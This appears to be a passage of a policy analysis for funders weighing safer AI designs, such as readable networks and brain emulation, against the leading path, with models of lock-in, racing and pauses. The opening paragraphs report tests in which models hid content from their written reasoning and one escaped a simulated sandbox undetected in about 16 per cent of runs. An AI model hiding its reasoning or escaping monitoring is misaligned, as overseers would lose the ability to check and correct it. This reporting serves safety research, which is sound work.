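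The institute has since tested new models before their release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

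In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. One model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs and escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the rest, or about 16 per cent of all runs. Earlier models escaped undetected in less than 15 per cent of the runs in which they tried. The monitor detected almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

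These results are good evidence that developers will need some other way to see what their models are doing, but weaker evidence that readable architectures can provide one. The tests do not show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Steerling-8B is also probably too weak to attempt the same escapes, so researchers can't yet compare the two kinds of model on this task.

Developers may also have cheaper ways to keep ordinary models readable. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller, equally capable one that reasons at length. This takes more computing power to run but doesn't require inventing a new kind of network. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that,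 other things being equal, companies choose architectures that have to write out long chains of reasoning.

Companies could still move toward models whose reasoning is harder to read. Some newer designs let a model pass internal numbers back to itself, or to other AI agents, without turning them into words. If companies adopted these designs because they performed better, written reasoning would become a poor substitute for a readable network. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* proposes that companies disclose, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

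### Can large models stay readable?

Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that very capable models may do complicated tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a larger model designed to be readable would still have circuits too big for anyone to follow. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey published in January 2026, concludes that models designed to be readable typically perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

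The results from Guide Labs are the best reply so far, because both the cost and the measures of readability improved over a thousandfold increase in compute. But leading models probably use thousands of times more compute than Steerling-8B, so the trend would have to continue over at least another thousandfold increase. The measures also depend on concepts from the developers' own labelling system, and a more capable model may use concepts that the system doesn't include.

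A model that performs well may still be only partly readable. Steerling-8B's concept layer contains 4 per cent of its parameters. The rest includes a fairly ordinary network that determines which concepts to activate. A user can see that a concept for medicines influenced a sentence, but not all the steps that led the model to use that concept. If the model were planning to deceive the user, the plan might be in the remainder that the named concepts don't cover, or appear as a harmless combination of named concepts.

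Sparse models can be interpreted in more detail, down to single weights, but people can explain only some of their nonzero weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule to describe those places, such as that the weight matters near words like "shouted". A weight passed only if its rule accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and applied to no more than half of the text. On text not used to write the rules, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. In another sparse model 9.6 per cent passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model of the same design.

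Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but most of the working weights still have no reliable short description. The share that do is somewhat higher among the weights that matter most, at about a quarter. These figures probably understate how much researchers could learn, because a weight can be part of a mechanism that people understand even if no short rule describes it alone.

Some purposes may not require a complete understanding of a model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to explain how an ordinary one behaves in a narrow but important area, such as deception or refusing dangerous requests. This would take much less work than explaining everything the model does. It is a reasonable way to improve the leading path, but a funder who wants a substitute that people can trust with important decisions needs a more complete explanation, because the unexplained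 part of the network could still cause a disaster.

Readable AI could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. A developer who understands why a model fails can often make it more capable, and Guide Labs presents easy correction as an advantage of its design. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give a precedent in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*: researchers first developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made models better at answering users' requests, and so more useful as products. An honest scientific predictor could similarly help people design better AI.

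The spillover is probably small now, because readable models are well behind the leading models, which companies are improving quickly without using readable ones. It would grow if the research started to succeed. But the usefulness that causes the spillover also makes companies more likely to adopt the safer design, so a funder can't avoid the spillover without losing some of the benefit. The tools for checking proofs seem less risky in this respect, since their main purpose is to establish that a plan or program meets a requirement.

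### Who pays for safer designs?

Delaney and colleagues also measured how much leading AI companies were investing in these ideas. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two, or about 3 per cent, were about "safety by design", meaning new kinds of AI that would be safe because of how they were built. Another 31 were about improving human feedback, and 19 were about interpreting networks after training.

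The count misses unpublished work, so the researchers also considered what companies could gain from safety research. It can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The researchers did not expect these incentives to become much stronger for safety by design, and thought the field might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

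Since then, OpenAI has published its weight-sparse models, although a similar review might count them as interpretability research. Much of the other new work has come from outside the three companies: from Guide Labs, a separate company; Kerce and Fox, who worked at a university research institute; LawZero, a non-profit; and ARIA, a government agency that has now given up its own specialised AI systems. Outside funding has therefore increased, as Delaney and colleagues hoped, but it is still very small. LawZero's initial $20 million a year is less than one ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions that Zador and colleagues say industry invests in AI each year.

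## Would developers wait for a slower path or switch to it?

An option is worth nothing if nobody will exercise it. In the two-stage example, the study cost 1, and there was a 6 per cent chance that the substitute would be both viable and needed, in which case using it gained 480. The study is therefore worth its cost only if the chance that a viable substitute is ready and adopted when needed is above 1 ÷ (0.06 × 480), or about 3.5 per cent. If there is an even chance that the substitute will be ready in time, developers would have to switch to it at least 7 per cent of the time when it is ready.

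Developers may not switch to a substitute even when it is ready, because by then the leading path may be so cheap and familiar that hardly anyone wants to leave it. They may also be willing to wait for something safer but fear that a rival will not.

### How experience favours the incumbent

Many technologies become cheaper as people make more of them. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. Economists call this relationship an experience curve. The cost of a unit is proportional to *z*^(−α), where *z* is the number of units ever made and α measures how fast people learn. For most technologies researchers have studied, each doubling cuts costs by between 5 and 40 per cent.

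Experience curves complicate the usual advice to spread investments because a technology, unlike a share, improves when people invest in it. Spreading money over several technologies protects against bad luck, while concentrating it on one speeds up learning. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) models this trade-off. A planner has to meet a fixed demand from two interchangeable technologies whose future costs are partly random. The planner chooses the mix that minimizes expected cost plus a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for a more cautious planner.

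In one of their cases, an established technology competes with a newcomer. Producers have already made 100 units of the incumbent, which costs 1 per unit and becomes 10 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. They have made only one unit of the challenger, which costs 2 and becomes 13 per cent cheaper with each doubling. Doubling takes one more unit for the challenger and another 100 for the incumbent. The table uses these figures and leaves out the random part of the costs.

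| Units still to be made | Cost per unit if all come from the incumbent | Cost per unit if all come from the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

A planner who cares only about expected cost should stay with the incumbent if future demand is below about 40 units and switch completely if it is higher. Way and colleagues found that even a very cautious planner would use the challenger only if demand was at least 20 units. When demand was high and the planner was at least moderately cautious, the best mix kept the incumbent for up to about 40 per cent of production.

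The best mix can change suddenly. For two very similar technologies, a small change in one learning rate moved the best split from roughly 80:20 to 20:80. Impatience can also favor the incumbent. In a version with two periods, a planner with little aversion to risk used only the challenger when later costs counted almost as much as present ones, but only the incumbent when they counted about a third as much. A company that expects the AI race to end in a few years has little reason to pay for learning that would take decades.

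A patient funder could pay for the challenger's early learning. In the example, the challenger's cost falls to 1 after five doublings, when producers have made 32 units. The 31 units after the first cost 37.5 in total, 6.5 more than 31 units from the incumbent at its starting price. Backers of solar power paid this kind of premium for years.

The comparison is less encouraging for slower paths to AI because the leading path is still improving quickly. Better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A slower path has to improve faster than that to catch up. A brain emulation also has no customers until it works, so its developers cannot learn from sales as solar panel manufacturers did. Developers of readable networks can sell their models from the start, so they have a better chance of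 cutting costs as they gain experience.

### How light-water reactors shut out their rivals

Nuclear power is a well-known case of lock-in. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use graphite with a gas coolant, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, light water was not an obvious choice in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

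In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explained how light water reactors beat other designs. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to want reactors, manufacturers already had years of experience with light water, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready for sale. Cowan reported that many people considered it inferior to some of them.

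Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite reactors the world standard, according to a book by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. France sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design. By the end of 1975, light water reactors dominated the world market, and their only remaining competitor was CANDU, a Canadian heavy-water reactor. The British and French programmes show that governments can fund an alternative for years without it gaining a lasting share of the market.

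*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer kind, even after severe accidents. Three Mile Island and Fukushima both used light-water reactors. After the accidents there, governments mostly ordered improvements to existing plants or closed them, and did not replace them with a different type of reactor.

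It is hard to prove that the world would have been better off with another design, because none of the others received as much development. Light-water reactors also had advantages, such as the compactness that suited them to submarines. But the case shows how a technology can gain its lead from a customer whose needs differ from everyone else's. Neural networks also benefited from other customers' needs, because they happened to run well on graphics chips designed for video games.

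### Google DeepMind's case for expecting no switch

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The company's safety plans assume that today's methods will remain dominant for the foreseeable future, partly because they have a head start in money and skills. The computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for 14 years. The cost of training leading systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or more than a thousandfold in total. Much of the equipment would be less useful for a different method. Universities and companies have also trained a large workforce in current methods, and people enrolled 6.8 million times in AI-related courses on Coursera in 2023 alone.

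The head start also weakens the incentive to invest in rival paths. While the leading path keeps improving, research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a successful alternative could make a company's existing data centres less valuable. Finally, Shah and colleagues know of no alternative that is close to competitive. Their two examples of alternatives are uploaded human minds and systems that rely very little on learning.

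They also give the counterargument that if the cost of building leading systems keeps growing exponentially, investors will have more reason to look for something cheaper. They still expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of research money, although they concede that science has often changed direction unexpectedly. A search for cheaper approaches would help a slower path only if that path was cheap, and brain emulation and the most readable networks are not.

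The argument applies more strongly to brain emulation than to readable networks. Shah and colleagues define the current approach broadly, as using large amounts of computing power for learning and search, which would include readable networks trained on data. A company would have to replace far more of its equipment and staff to switch to emulation than to switch to readable networks.

Safety research can add to lock-in. Google DeepMind favours methods it could quickly apply to the systems it already builds, which is sensible if powerful AI may arrive by 2030. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another approach replaced the current one. A company considering a switch would therefore have to give up much of its safety work along with its products, and might reasonably prefer to stay with the dangers it knows.

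These incentives strengthen the case for outside funding but weaken the case for expecting anyone to use the results.

### Why rivals might deploy at an expected loss

Lock-in would matter less if developers became frightened enough of the leading path to stop using it, but fear of a shared disaster may not make competitors stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies this problem with an option game, a model of when to exercise an option that a rival could exercise first.

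The model has two identical developers, and either can deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of producing a safe system. A safe system is worth *V*, and in the basic version the first developer gets nearly all of that value. An unsafe system costs each developer *D*, whichever of them deployed it. More time for safety research raises π, but nobody can reverse a deployment. Leaving out the small share that goes to the second developer, the expected payoffs are:

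- for deploying first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for letting the rival deploy first, −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so the gain from going first is π*V* − *I*, however large *D* is. A developer prefers to go first when *V* is above *I*/π, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because each developer would deploy there despite expecting a loss.

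Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the developer that deploys it first and costs 10 to deploy. If it is unsafe, which has a 30 per cent chance, each developer loses 500, whoever deployed it. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 70 − 150 − 10 = −90, while letting the rival go first has an expected payoff of −150, so going first is better by 60. If each developer would lose 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −240 and −300, and going first is still better by 60.

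With the original loss of 500, the developers would start competing to deploy when AGI was worth only about 14. A single developer with no rival would wait until it was worth about 229, and a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth 443. A larger disaster raises the last two thresholds but not the first, so the suicide region grows.

If neither developer deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −90. Both would wait if each could be sure that the other would wait indefinitely, but they expect the waiting to end. Suppose both know that AGI will be worth more than 229 in two years. Each then expects its rival to deploy at that point and leave it with −150, so it would rather deploy a little earlier. The rival reasons the same way, so the planned date keeps getting earlier until one of them deploys when AGI is worth about 14. Both then have an expected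 payoff of −150.

The result therefore depends heavily on what developers believe about each other. Tan discusses a RAND model in which both sides can agree to be careful if the harm from unsafe AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan argues that this model covers a choice made before a race starts, while the option game covers a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but developers can still negotiate during a race, and the option game leaves that out.

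The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also doubtful. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and the first to release a better one has not taken the whole market. If the second developer received 30 per cent of the value, the advantage of going first would fall from 60 to 18. However, companies and governments may race because they expect the winner to take everything, whether or not they are right.

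### Policies that would weaken the race

Tan proposes two main policies. One imposes a penalty on the first developer but not on its rival. The other shares the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that obliges the winner to distribute part of its profits. The table shows how these and other changes affect the example.

| Change to the example | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|
| No change | 60 |
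| The disaster would cost each developer 1,000 | 60 |
| Each developer thinks its rival's AI has a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe | 110 |
| Both learn that AI has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe | 40 |
| The second developer gets 30 per cent of the value | 18 |
| The first developer pays 100 if its AI is unsafe | 30 |
| The first developer pays 200 if its AI is unsafe | 0 |

For developers to wait as long as the planner would, either the penalty would have to be 1,000, which is twice what each developer loses in a disaster, or the second developer would have to receive about 48 per cent of the value. Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but notes that smaller penalties would still help. When AGI is worth 100, a penalty of 200 is enough to remove the advantage of going first.

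No court could collect a fine after human extinction, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the fine before they deploy. They would lose the deposit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This is more practical than the penalty in the equations, which applies only when the AI turns out to be unsafe. But it requires an agreed safety test, and none exists yet for highly capable AI.

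If inspections show that a rival is years away from AGI, the leading developer can take its time, but the rival may hurry to release something unsafe first if it learns that the leader is about to deploy. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

The race gets worse if each developer thinks its rival is more likely to cause a disaster. Each then has an additional reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger the more serious the disaster would be. Several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way.

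A finished substitute would also change the developers' payoffs. If a developer could instead deploy a perfectly safe system worth 50 at a cost of 20, it would gain 30 instead of losing 90. But the developers start to compete when AGI is worth only 14, so the substitute would have to be ready very early. A policy that makes them wait therefore adds more value to a slower path than to one that is nearly finished.

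### Speed limits on AI development

A pause postpones the option's expiry date. Governments could also slow development without stopping it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should do this when a company knows more about its technology than the regulator does.

As in Fisher and Hanemann's analysis, some information comes only from acting, some arrives with time, and expansion cannot be reversed. The company in the model may want to expand too quickly because it gains more than its share of the benefits or bears less than its share of the harm.

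Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow training runs to double in size this year, then permit no growth next year if safety tests go badly. The regulator should set the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. A company that privately learned of a danger could still go more slowly, and in the model this never makes society worse off. A tax is less reliable because the right rate depends on how much the company expects to gain, which the regulator does not know.

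They prove that an adjustable limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants. Under slightly narrower conditions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. A regulator that promised to pause for twenty years, for example, would want to end the pause early if it learned after five years that AI was safe. The result also holds if the technology can become safer over time, for instance through safety research. That possibility gives the regulator another reason to go slowly.

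The model does not estimate how long a government should wait. It also has only one company and a regulator whose limits the company cannot break, so it does not address the problem Tan describes. Its main lesson for a funder is that how long the option lasts would probably depend on a series of reviews. A slower path that could show convincing progress at each review would give the regulator a reason to keep the limit in place.

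### What a year's delay could buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for a shorter delay, in the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything. The figures come mainly from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not measurements. With no slowdown, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped, so the regulator can allow each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late. The regulator also wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

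The regulator may be unable to keep both promises. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and uses all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take about 17 months, which fits into the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

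Gan's main proposal is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat the original development schedule. By then, computing power has grown fourfold, so the company needs only an eighth of it, rather than half, to develop AI at the original speed. Nearly all the rest can go to safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

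A slowdown can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Each step to a stronger model adds danger, but so does continuing to run existing models, and a slowdown gives those models more time to cause harm. If safety research achieves nothing, two of the slowdowns Gan considers raise the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 and 16.8 percentage points. Even then, an early one-year pause lowers it by 4.7 points, because developers have more computing power afterwards and spend less time with each dangerous model. A one-year pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

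In Gan's scenario, the delay helps by making the leading path safer, so a successful pause would reduce the need for a substitute. The substitute would be most valuable if safety research turned out to be unproductive, but then developers would have to wait much longer. One way of enforcing the monthly limit delays development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Both delays are far longer than the lead over a rival allows.

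Waiting for brain emulation would mean using existing AI for even longer. In the scenario, the first model in the period has about a 0.24 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If people kept using it for 20 years and safety research achieved nothing, the total risk would be about 43 per cent. If research progressed steadily at the assumed rate, the total would be less than 3 per cent. A pause of that length would therefore have to begin with AI that was already fairly safe, or include a lot of productive safety work.

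### How long has anyone actually waited?

Anthropic is the clearest recent example of voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

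The training delay probably has very little effect on the wider race. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Its competitors can also continue their work.

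| Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Postponement of dangerous capabilities by Anthropic's training delay | 2 to 3 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks |
| Extra time for a readable design that needs twice the computing power | 3 months |
| Delay that the leading developers could afford in Gan's scenario | 12 months |
| Extra time for a readable design that needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | 19 to 29 months |
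| Human brain emulation with help from superintelligent AI | 1 year or more |
| Human brain emulation without that help | 20 years or more |

The leading developers could probably wait for a readable design that was only slightly less efficient than ordinary networks. They would lose their lead if they waited for the most readable designs or for brain emulation, unless their rivals waited too. If everything went well, developers might achieve brain emulation within a one-year pause with help from superintelligent AI, but they would have to build that AI first.

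Anthropic's decision is still some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tan's model, in which no developer in a race would wait voluntarily, because a company in a strong position gave up some time for safety. But six weeks is a short delay, and it may not have set Anthropic back much. The company also plans to use the time to improve security and alignment on the leading path, which would not help develop a substitute.

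### What could force a switch?

In the pessimistic version of the two-stage example, doubling the chance that a substitute is ready and adopted, from 10 to 20 per cent, would add 2.88 to the value of the study, which is more than the study's net value of 1.88. Work on the conditions for a switch could therefore be worth as much as the technical research, and it could fail for different reasons.

A law could ban AI systems above a certain level of risk, and developers would then need a safer design to stay in business. A law could instead cap computing power, which regulators can observe more easily than risk, but this could block the most readable networks and brain emulation, since both need far more computing power than an ordinary model of similar ability. A limit on risk would treat every design equally, but regulators would need a credible way to assess risk. A law in one country would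 also lose much of its support if a foreign rival was about to take the lead.

Liability works more gradually, by making dangerous systems more expensive to deploy. It could be useful against harms such as a failed power grid, but it is much weaker against a global catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage. Deposits like those Tan recommends would help, but governments would have to require them of every serious competitor.

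An accident may not be enough to make developers switch to a slower path. Tan doubts that even a serious one would slow the race unless it led to new rules, because fear of a larger disaster does not change the advantage of going first. This is slightly too pessimistic, since an accident could also convince developers that AI is less likely to be safe, which would make the prize less certain. In the example, however, the chance of a safe system would have to fall from 70 to 10 per cent before the advantage disappeared. The reactor accidents also suggest that when a dominant technology fails and no substitute is ready, governments tend to repair it or use less of it. A funder who hopes that an accident will create demand for a slower path therefore needs to have that path close to completion beforehand.

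Of these measures, only an agreement between states could plausibly provide the twenty years that brain emulation may need. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that countries can agree to replace a profitable technology. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes within a few years. But Bostrom's warning about imperfect bans applies to AI, since one secret project could win the race or cause the disaster. Governments would need to monitor large data centres, and each would need to believe it would share in the benefits. They could promise every member access to the slower path's results, which would give countries behind in AI a reason to support both the pause and the research.

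The agreement would also have to last. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused during a pause could make AI advance very quickly once the pause ended. If the agreement collapsed after ten years with emulation half finished, the world would still have no substitute and could face a faster and more dangerous race than the one it had postponed.

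## How can funders decide when the probabilities are unknown?

Nobody knows how likely governments are to agree on a long pause, or how likely the leading path is to need replacing. Funders can still ask how large these probabilities would have to be for the money to be well spent, and then judge whether they could plausibly be that large.

### A break-even test

The test uses seven quantities:

- *N* is the chance that the leading path proves too dangerous to rely on.
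- *T* is how much the funding raises the chance that a substitute is ready in time.
- *S* is the chance that developers then switch to it.
- *R* is how much the switch lowers the probability of catastrophe.
- *H* is the probability of catastrophe that the programme adds through spillover.
- *C* is the programme's cost.
- *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, in the same currency.

The funder should estimate *T*, *S* and *R* on the assumption that the leading path has proved dangerous, because the same obstacle may affect both paths. The programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by *N* × *T* × *S* × *R* and raises it by *H*, so it makes the world safer if

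*N* × *T* × *S* × *R* > *H*.

To pay for itself, it must also cover its cost. Its net benefit in money is (*N* × *T* × *S* × *R* − *H*) × *L*, which is more than *C* if

*N* × *T* × *S* × *R* > *C*/*L* + *H*.

Suppose *N* is 0.3, *T* is 0.01, *S* is 0.2 and *R* is 0.5. The programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0003, or 300 in a million. If it costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, *C*/*L* is 0.00001, or 10 in a million. The programme easily passes, and would still pass at ten times the price. But spillover that added just 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would cancel the whole benefit, so spillover matters far more than money. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost much more than $100 trillion, which would make the price matter even less but would not reduce *H*.

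The programme can also fail without any spillover. If *T* is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the benefit is only 3 in a million, less than the cost of 10. With the other inputs unchanged, *T* has to be at least about 1 in 3,000 for the benefit to cover the cost.

### Testing emulation and readable networks

The same test can compare $100 million spent on brain emulation with $100 million spent on readable networks. *C*/*L* is then 1 in a million. *N* stays at 0.3 because both programmes insure against the same danger.

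The earlier estimate was that $100 million would add at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of finishing emulation before a pause collapsed. If the chance of a suitable pause is 10 per cent, *T* is 0.0009. In the table below, the unfavourable case uses a 1 per cent chance of a pause. The favourable case uses 50 per cent and assumes that early research saves three times as much time.

*R* depends on the second transition, from emulations to designed AI. Suppose the leading path would certainly cause a catastrophe if nobody switched. In the favourable version of the earlier example, emulations brought a 5 per cent risk of their own and halved the later risk. The total risk would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 53 per cent, so *R* is a little under 0.5. In the unfavourable version, *R* is only about 0.06.

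In the earlier example with a shared obstacle, readable networks had an 8 per cent chance of being viable if the leading path proved unsafe. If $100 million adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a viable design is finished in time, *T* is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. *R* is uncertain because the parts of a network that nobody can explain could still be dangerous.

*S* has the same range in both cases. Companies could switch to a readable network more easily, but the figures for emulation already assume a pause, during which governments could insist on a switch.

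| Programme and case | *T* | *S* | *R* | Fall in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, unfavourable | 0.00009 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Emulation, middle | 0.0009 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Emulation, favourable | 0.0135 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,013 |
| Readable networks, unfavourable | 0.0008 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Readable networks, middle | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 48 |
| Readable networks, favourable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3,750 |

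Without spillover, only the unfavourable case for emulation fails to cover its cost. To include spillover, the funder has to convert days of faster AI progress into a probability of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a one-year pause at the start of the most dangerous period lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, or from 25 to 10 per cent in a lower-risk version. The lower-risk version, which is closer to an *N* of 0.3, implies that each day of preparation lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or 410 in a million.

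By the earlier estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. That makes *H* about 330 in a million, twenty times the benefit in the middle case. Even the lowest estimate of the speed-up, four hours, gives an *H* of about 70 in a million. In the middle case, emulation passes only if the speed-up is less than an hour. This result is worse for emulation than the earlier comparison of days gained with days lost, because a day saved on emulation now counts only if the leading path is dangerous, developers switch and the switch helps.

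The conversion may exaggerate the harm, since a day of preparation is probably worth more once researchers have dangerous models to study. Even if a day were worth only a tenth as much, though, *H* would still be twice the benefit in the middle case. Emulation passes in the favourable case even with the full 330.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for readable networks. If the same money brought advanced AI forward by a tenth of a day, *H* would be about 41, which would cancel most of the benefit in the middle case.

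### How likely is the leading path to prove too dangerous?

Some of the best public evidence on *N* comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also argued that severe misalignment (goals the developers did not intend) was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it was present throughout a model's behaviour. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document.

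METR's review of this argument in October was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

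The review is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but *N* concerns much more capable ones. If those models were safe mainly because they could not do much harm, that protection will disappear as models become more capable.

A funder also learns little from a reassuring report if the company would probably have published one even if the path were dangerous. Suppose *N* is 0.3 beforehand, and the company would publish a reassuring report 90 per cent of the time if the leading path would turn out safe and 70 per cent of the time if it would not. After a reassuring report, the funder should lower *N* only to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.63) = 0.25. If better methods reduced the 70 per cent to 10 per cent, *N* would fall to about 0.05.

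Outsiders see only part of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Even unredacted, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

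A funder with limited time should concentrate on *T* and *H*, because a precise value of *N* would not settle the funding decision. Raising *N* from 0.1 to 0.75 multiplies the benefit by 7.5, but the estimates of *T* for emulation differ by a factor of 150.

### Why large stakes do not settle the question

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, spending $1 billion is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the loss is a hundred times larger, a reduction of 1 in 10 million is enough. Nobody can distinguish a programme with such a small benefit from one that does nothing or does slight harm. The same reasoning could justify funding both a project to build brain emulations and a campaign to ban them.

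In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) use this kind of argument to support spending on governments' ability to respond to AI. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now but to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" preparing for it. In their view, even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost a thousand times over. They warn against measures that backfire, but their argument would support almost any project with a small chance of helping, so funders cannot use it to choose between projects.

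Economic models of extinction risk are similarly limited. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the wealth that very advanced AI could create against the chance that it kills everyone. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies a lot of spending on safety, and that the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. The second conclusion assumes that extra wealth can improve people's lives only up to a point. Otherwise, the benefits of abundance could outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce that chance. These results are a reason to increase the total budget for safety, but not to choose emulation over something else.

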